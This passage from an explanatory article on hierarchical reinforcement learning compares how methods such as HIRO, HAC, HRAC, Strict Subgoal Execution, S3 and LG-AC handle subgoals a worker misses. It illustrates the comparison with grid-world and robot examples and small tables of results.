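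Suppose a manager once told an untrained worker on a line to move five units east, and the worker took three one-unit steps west instead. The current worker always steps one unit towards its subgoal. Given the original subgoal, each of its actions would differ from the recorded one by 2, for a score of −½ × (4 + 4 + 4) = −6. Given the candidate "three units west", its actions would match exactly, for a score of 0. HIRO therefore replaces the manager's recorded subgoal with "three units west", so the record correctly shows what the current worker does with that subgoal.

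The same procedure can remove useful evidence at the wall. Suppose the manager sets (1, 0) and the current worker stands still at (−1, 0). It would also stand still if its subgoal were (−1, 0), so both candidates fit the recorded actions equally well. If HIRO picks (−1, 0), the record no longer shows that setting (1, 0) was useless. Exact ties are unlikely in a real system, but small differences in the actions could determine which label HIRO picks. This follows from the formula, but Nachum and colleagues don't report how often it happened.

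In tests, HIRO without the correction still did quite well, but the full version did clearly better in Ant Push and Ant Fall. The benefit of updating old records therefore outweighed any harm from lost evidence, at least in those two tasks.

HAC's hindsight relabelling hides the fault more consistently, because it always replaces a missed subgoal with the place the worker reached. At the wall, the record lists (−1, 0) as the manager's subgoal and marks it as reached. In other records, the worker started at (1, 5) and reached (1, 0), so the manager's network may wrongly estimate that (1, 0) is also a good subgoal from behind the wall.

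Wang, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout*, add that hindsight labels fit the worker that produced the record, not the current one. They also criticize HIRO's scores for comparing actions in the recorded states, since a worker that acted differently on the first step would be in a different state by the second. Their version uses a learned simulator to predict where the current worker would go.

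Levy and colleagues counter the problem in HAC with *subgoal testing*. For some of the manager's subgoals, the worker acts without its usual random exploration. If the worker still misses the subgoal, the manager receives a penalty for the subgoal it originally set. Exploration is turned off because a random action could make the worker miss a good subgoal.

The table compares what the manager's records contain after it sets (1, 0) and the worker stays at the wall:

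| Training method | Subgoal in the record | Outcome in the record |
|---|---|---|
| No relabelling | (1, 0) | No task reward, robot still at (−1, 0) |
| HIRO's relabelling | (1, 0) or a subgoal near (−1, 0) | No task reward, robot still at (−1, 0) |
| Hindsight relabelling | (−1, 0) | Subgoal reached, no task reward |
| Hindsight relabelling with a subgoal test | (−1, 0), and (1, 0) in a second record | A penalty in the second record |

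Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the penalty is 10 and the manager loses 1 for each subgoal that doesn't complete the task. Setting (1, 0) straight away then earns −10 in a test, while the three subgoals that lead round the wall earn −2 in total.

But a subgoal test only detects when a worker misses its subgoal. A worker that drives over a bomb and then reaches its subgoal passes the test. So does a worker that stands at the wall, two units from its subgoal, if the tolerance is 2.5 units. The manager can learn about these failures only from the task reward.

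### Which subgoals should the manager be allowed to set?

A designer can also restrict the manager to subgoals that the worker can reach before the command ends. *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* introduces HRAC, a system based on this idea. If a command lasts k steps, the manager should only set subgoals that the worker can reach within k steps.

The paper proves that this restriction need not make the best plan worse. The manager can replace a distant subgoal with the place k steps along a shortest route from the robot to that subgoal. The first part of a shortest route is itself a shortest route to wherever it ends, so a worker that always takes shortest routes can still make the same next k moves. On the wall grid with k = 5, the manager can replace (1, 0) with (−1, 5), then (1, 2), then (1, 0).

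The proof makes four assumptions:

- Actions have no random effects.
- The robot can get from any state to any other.
- The worker always takes a shortest route.
- Each subgoal corresponds to one state.

These assumptions exclude most of the faults discussed so far. A worker that waits at a wall doesn't take the shortest route, a block stuck in a passage can't be freed, and a position doesn't specify speed or fuel. The proof therefore shows that the restriction is harmless when the worker is good, but not that it repairs a bad worker.

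In practice it can help, but only if k is small, because a straight line and the actual route can differ less over a few steps. If k = 12 on the wall grid, (1, 0) is within reach, so the manager may set it as a subgoal. The earlier calculation showed that a worker with a distance reward will still wait at the wall during a 12-step command.

HRAC learns which places are within k steps of each other from the routes that its workers have taken at different stages of training. It then penalises the manager in proportion to

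max(d/k − 1, 0)

where d is the estimated travel distance to the subgoal. With k = 5, a subgoal 12 steps away gives 1.4, and any subgoal within five steps gives 0.

The 2020 experiments compared HRAC with HIRO and three other hierarchies on five tasks, with five runs each. HRAC matched HIRO in a grid maze with frequent task rewards and outperformed every other method on the other four tasks. It also outperformed a version that gave the manager a negative reward for each subgoal out of reach, similar to HAC's penalty. According to the paper, this is because HRAC's penalty depends smoothly on the subgoal and so provides a direction in which to shift it during training, while a negative reward only marks the subgoal as bad.

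Hwang and colleagues take a stricter approach in Strict Subgoal Execution (2025). They argue that hindsight relabelling leads the manager to keep choosing ineffective subgoals, so that the robot needs many decisions to finish a task and each decision gets little credit. Their system instead stores up to two records when the worker misses a subgoal:

1. A *failure record* keeps the original subgoal, with a reward of 0 and the end of the episode as its result. The manager loses everything it could have earned afterwards.
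2. A *partial-success record* replaces the subgoal with the last waypoint the worker reached, along with the task reward collected up to that point. If the worker reached no waypoint, the system leaves this record out.

The waypoints come from a graph of the goal space, which the system uses to find the lowest-weight path to each subgoal. The system raises the weight of links that lead to places where the worker often fails. It multiplies a link's weight by five times the failure rate at the link's far end, or by 1 if that is larger. A failure rate of 40% doubles the weight, while a rate of 10% leaves it unchanged. If the graph at first contained a link straight through the wall, repeated failures would raise that link's weight until the path around the wall had a lower total weight.

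Ending the episode after every miss could make the manager too cautious, so a separate policy handles exploration. It chooses the final goal, the best subgoal known so far, or a rarely visited place, each a third of the time.

Hwang and colleagues tested the system on nine robot tasks, where it outperformed seven earlier methods. In one task, a four-legged robot had to collect two keys before going to its goal. After about 3 million steps, the manager completed the task with just three subgoals. When they replaced the strict records with hindsight relabelling or ordinary records, the system failed to learn this task at all. This is strong evidence that the manager needs to learn about misses, at least in this system. But the strict records also end episodes early and change how credit reaches the manager, so hidden misses may not account for the whole difference.

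Srivastava and Jerath's system, S3 (2026), uses the potential mentioned earlier to encourage subgoals with predictable results. A network predicts where the worker will end a command, as a spread of possible places, and a wider spread gives the subgoal a lower potential. They added this to HRAC and trained each system for 5 million steps, with five runs. These are the average success rates with their standard errors:

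| Task | S3 | HIRO | HRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Fall | 37.4 ± 5.4% | 5.9 ± 5.9% | 0% |
| Ant Push | 18.6 ± 10.7% | 13.4 ± 10.1% | 18.0 ± 18.0% |
| Ant Maze | 82.7 ± 2.4% | 79.0 ± 6.7% | 83.2 ± 3.9% |

S3 has a clear advantage only in Ant Fall. In Ant Push, the three averages are too close to tell apart. HRAC's average there equals its standard error, which for success rates is possible only if four of its five runs never succeeded. The fifth must have succeeded in about 90% of episodes.

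HIRO's results are also much lower than in 2018, especially in Ant Push, where they fell from 92% to 13%. The two figures aren't directly comparable because Nachum and colleagues reported the best policy found within 10 million steps, twice as many as Srivastava and Jerath used. Still, the difference suggests that a manager's ability to work around its worker depends heavily on the training conditions.

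A worker can also be predictable without being useful. If it always waits at the wall, it is perfectly predictable, so S3's extra reward gives the manager no reason to avoid the subgoal behind the wall. Srivastava and Jerath mention that the squared distance between the subgoal and the worker's final position could replace the spread. Waiting at the wall would then count as a miss of two units. They didn't test this version, but in Ant Push they found that the worker's predicted end points moved closer to the subgoal during training, rather than collapsing around the worker's starting position.

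For three made-up cases, the table shows whether each method's added rule would discourage the manager from setting a subgoal. The task reward might still discourage the manager where the rule doesn't.

| Worker's behaviour | HRAC with k = 5 | Strict Subgoal Execution | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits at the wall, 12 steps from its subgoal | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ends up in a different place each time, often short of its subgoal | Only if the subgoal is too far away | Yes | Yes |
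| Drives over a bomb and always arrives | No | No | No |

### Finding out which level failed

When a hierarchy fails, its task success rate doesn't show whether the manager chose badly or the worker behaved badly. Researchers can separate the two by giving every worker the same fixed planner.

Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud (2026) used this design in *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* to compare ways of learning from subgoals. They gave every method the same basic learning algorithm and the same kind of route from a handcrafted planner, so they could attribute differences in success to how each policy learned to move. Unlike the manager in an ordinary hierarchy, the planner helps only during training, and afterwards the policy receives just the final goal.

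One method, RIS, trains the policy to act for a distant goal as it would for a subgoal halfway there. It did well in three navigation tasks but much worse with two simulated walking robots. In one example, a one-legged robot jumped towards its goal and couldn't regain its balance. The subgoals specified only a position along the track, so a jump that reached one could still make the next one impossible to reach. This failure is a subgoal gap. A poor choice of route can't explain it, because other methods succeeded with the same planner.

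Another method used potential-based shaping, with the potential set to minus the number of subgoals left. Falling ended the episode and set the potential to 0, so a robot that fell with eight subgoals left would receive a shaping reward of 8. The method failed badly on tasks where a fall ended the episode, and Serris and colleagues attribute this partly to the reward for falling. Their explanation matches the earlier prediction that a worker may gain by ending an episode, though the learner here was a single policy with a planner.

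Serris and colleagues' method, LG-AC, rewards the policy for every subgoal on the planned route, not only the next one. If three subgoals remain, a robot that jumps to the first and falls earns 1, while one that stays upright and reaches all three earns 3 before discounting. This reduces the subgoal gap because reaching a subgoal in a good state helps the policy earn the later rewards. LG-AC had the best average success across the five tasks, with 30 runs of each method. It needs more computation as the number of subgoals grows, and Serris and colleagues leave open how well it would work with a manager that is still learning.

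In an ordinary hierarchy, researchers can get part of the way by recording subgoal success and task success separately. Here are made-up results for 100 episodes:

| | Task succeeded | Task failed |
|---|---|---|
| Worker reached every subgoal | 50 | 30 |
| Worker missed at least one | 5 | 15 |

In 30 of the 45 failures, the worker reached every subgoal, so more accurate arrivals wouldn't help in those episodes, even though the overall success rate of 55% might suggest that the worker needs more training. The cause must be a subgoal gap or a bad choice by the manager. Running the same worker with a reliable planner can help tell these apart. If most of the 30 failures disappear, the manager was probably choosing badly. If they remain, the worker is probably arriving in bad states.

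For the 15 failures with a missed subgoal, the worker's return can separate a reward gap from a lack of skill, as described earlier.

Replacing the manager with a new planner can also expose faults in the worker that the original manager had learned to work around. In the button example, a sensible planner would set (5, 0), and the robot would stop two units short. The worker already had this fault, but the task success rate didn't show it because the original manager always set (7, 0).

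### Giving the worker some of the task reward

A designer can rely less on the manager by adding the task reward to the worker's own. Vezhnevets and colleagues did this in FeUdal Networks, and a version whose worker learned only from the manager's reward did worse. Director's worker normally earns reward only for matching its goal, but performance improved further when Hafner and colleagues added the task reward in a 2022 experiment. Both results suggest that the manager doesn't fully make up for what the worker's reward leaves out. But Hafner and colleagues also pointed out that when a worker needs the task reward, the manager's contribution is less clear, since the worker may be solving much of the task itself.

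Wang and colleagues pass task information to the worker less directly. Their system predicts the state the worker's next action would lead to and evaluates it with the manager's value estimates. This is meant to keep the worker out of places that look good for the current subgoal but are bad for the task, such as the near side of a wall.

With either approach, the worker no longer suits every task. Suppose a worker earns 3 for following a command to go east, but earns a task reward of 5 for going west to the exit. It learns to ignore the command and go west. If someone then moves the exit to the east, the worker has to unlearn this, while a worker trained only to follow commands would need no retraining. This matters little if the robot will only work in one maze. But if a designer wants to train one worker and reuse it with new managers in other mazes, mixing in the task reward removes much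 of the reason for separating the two levels.
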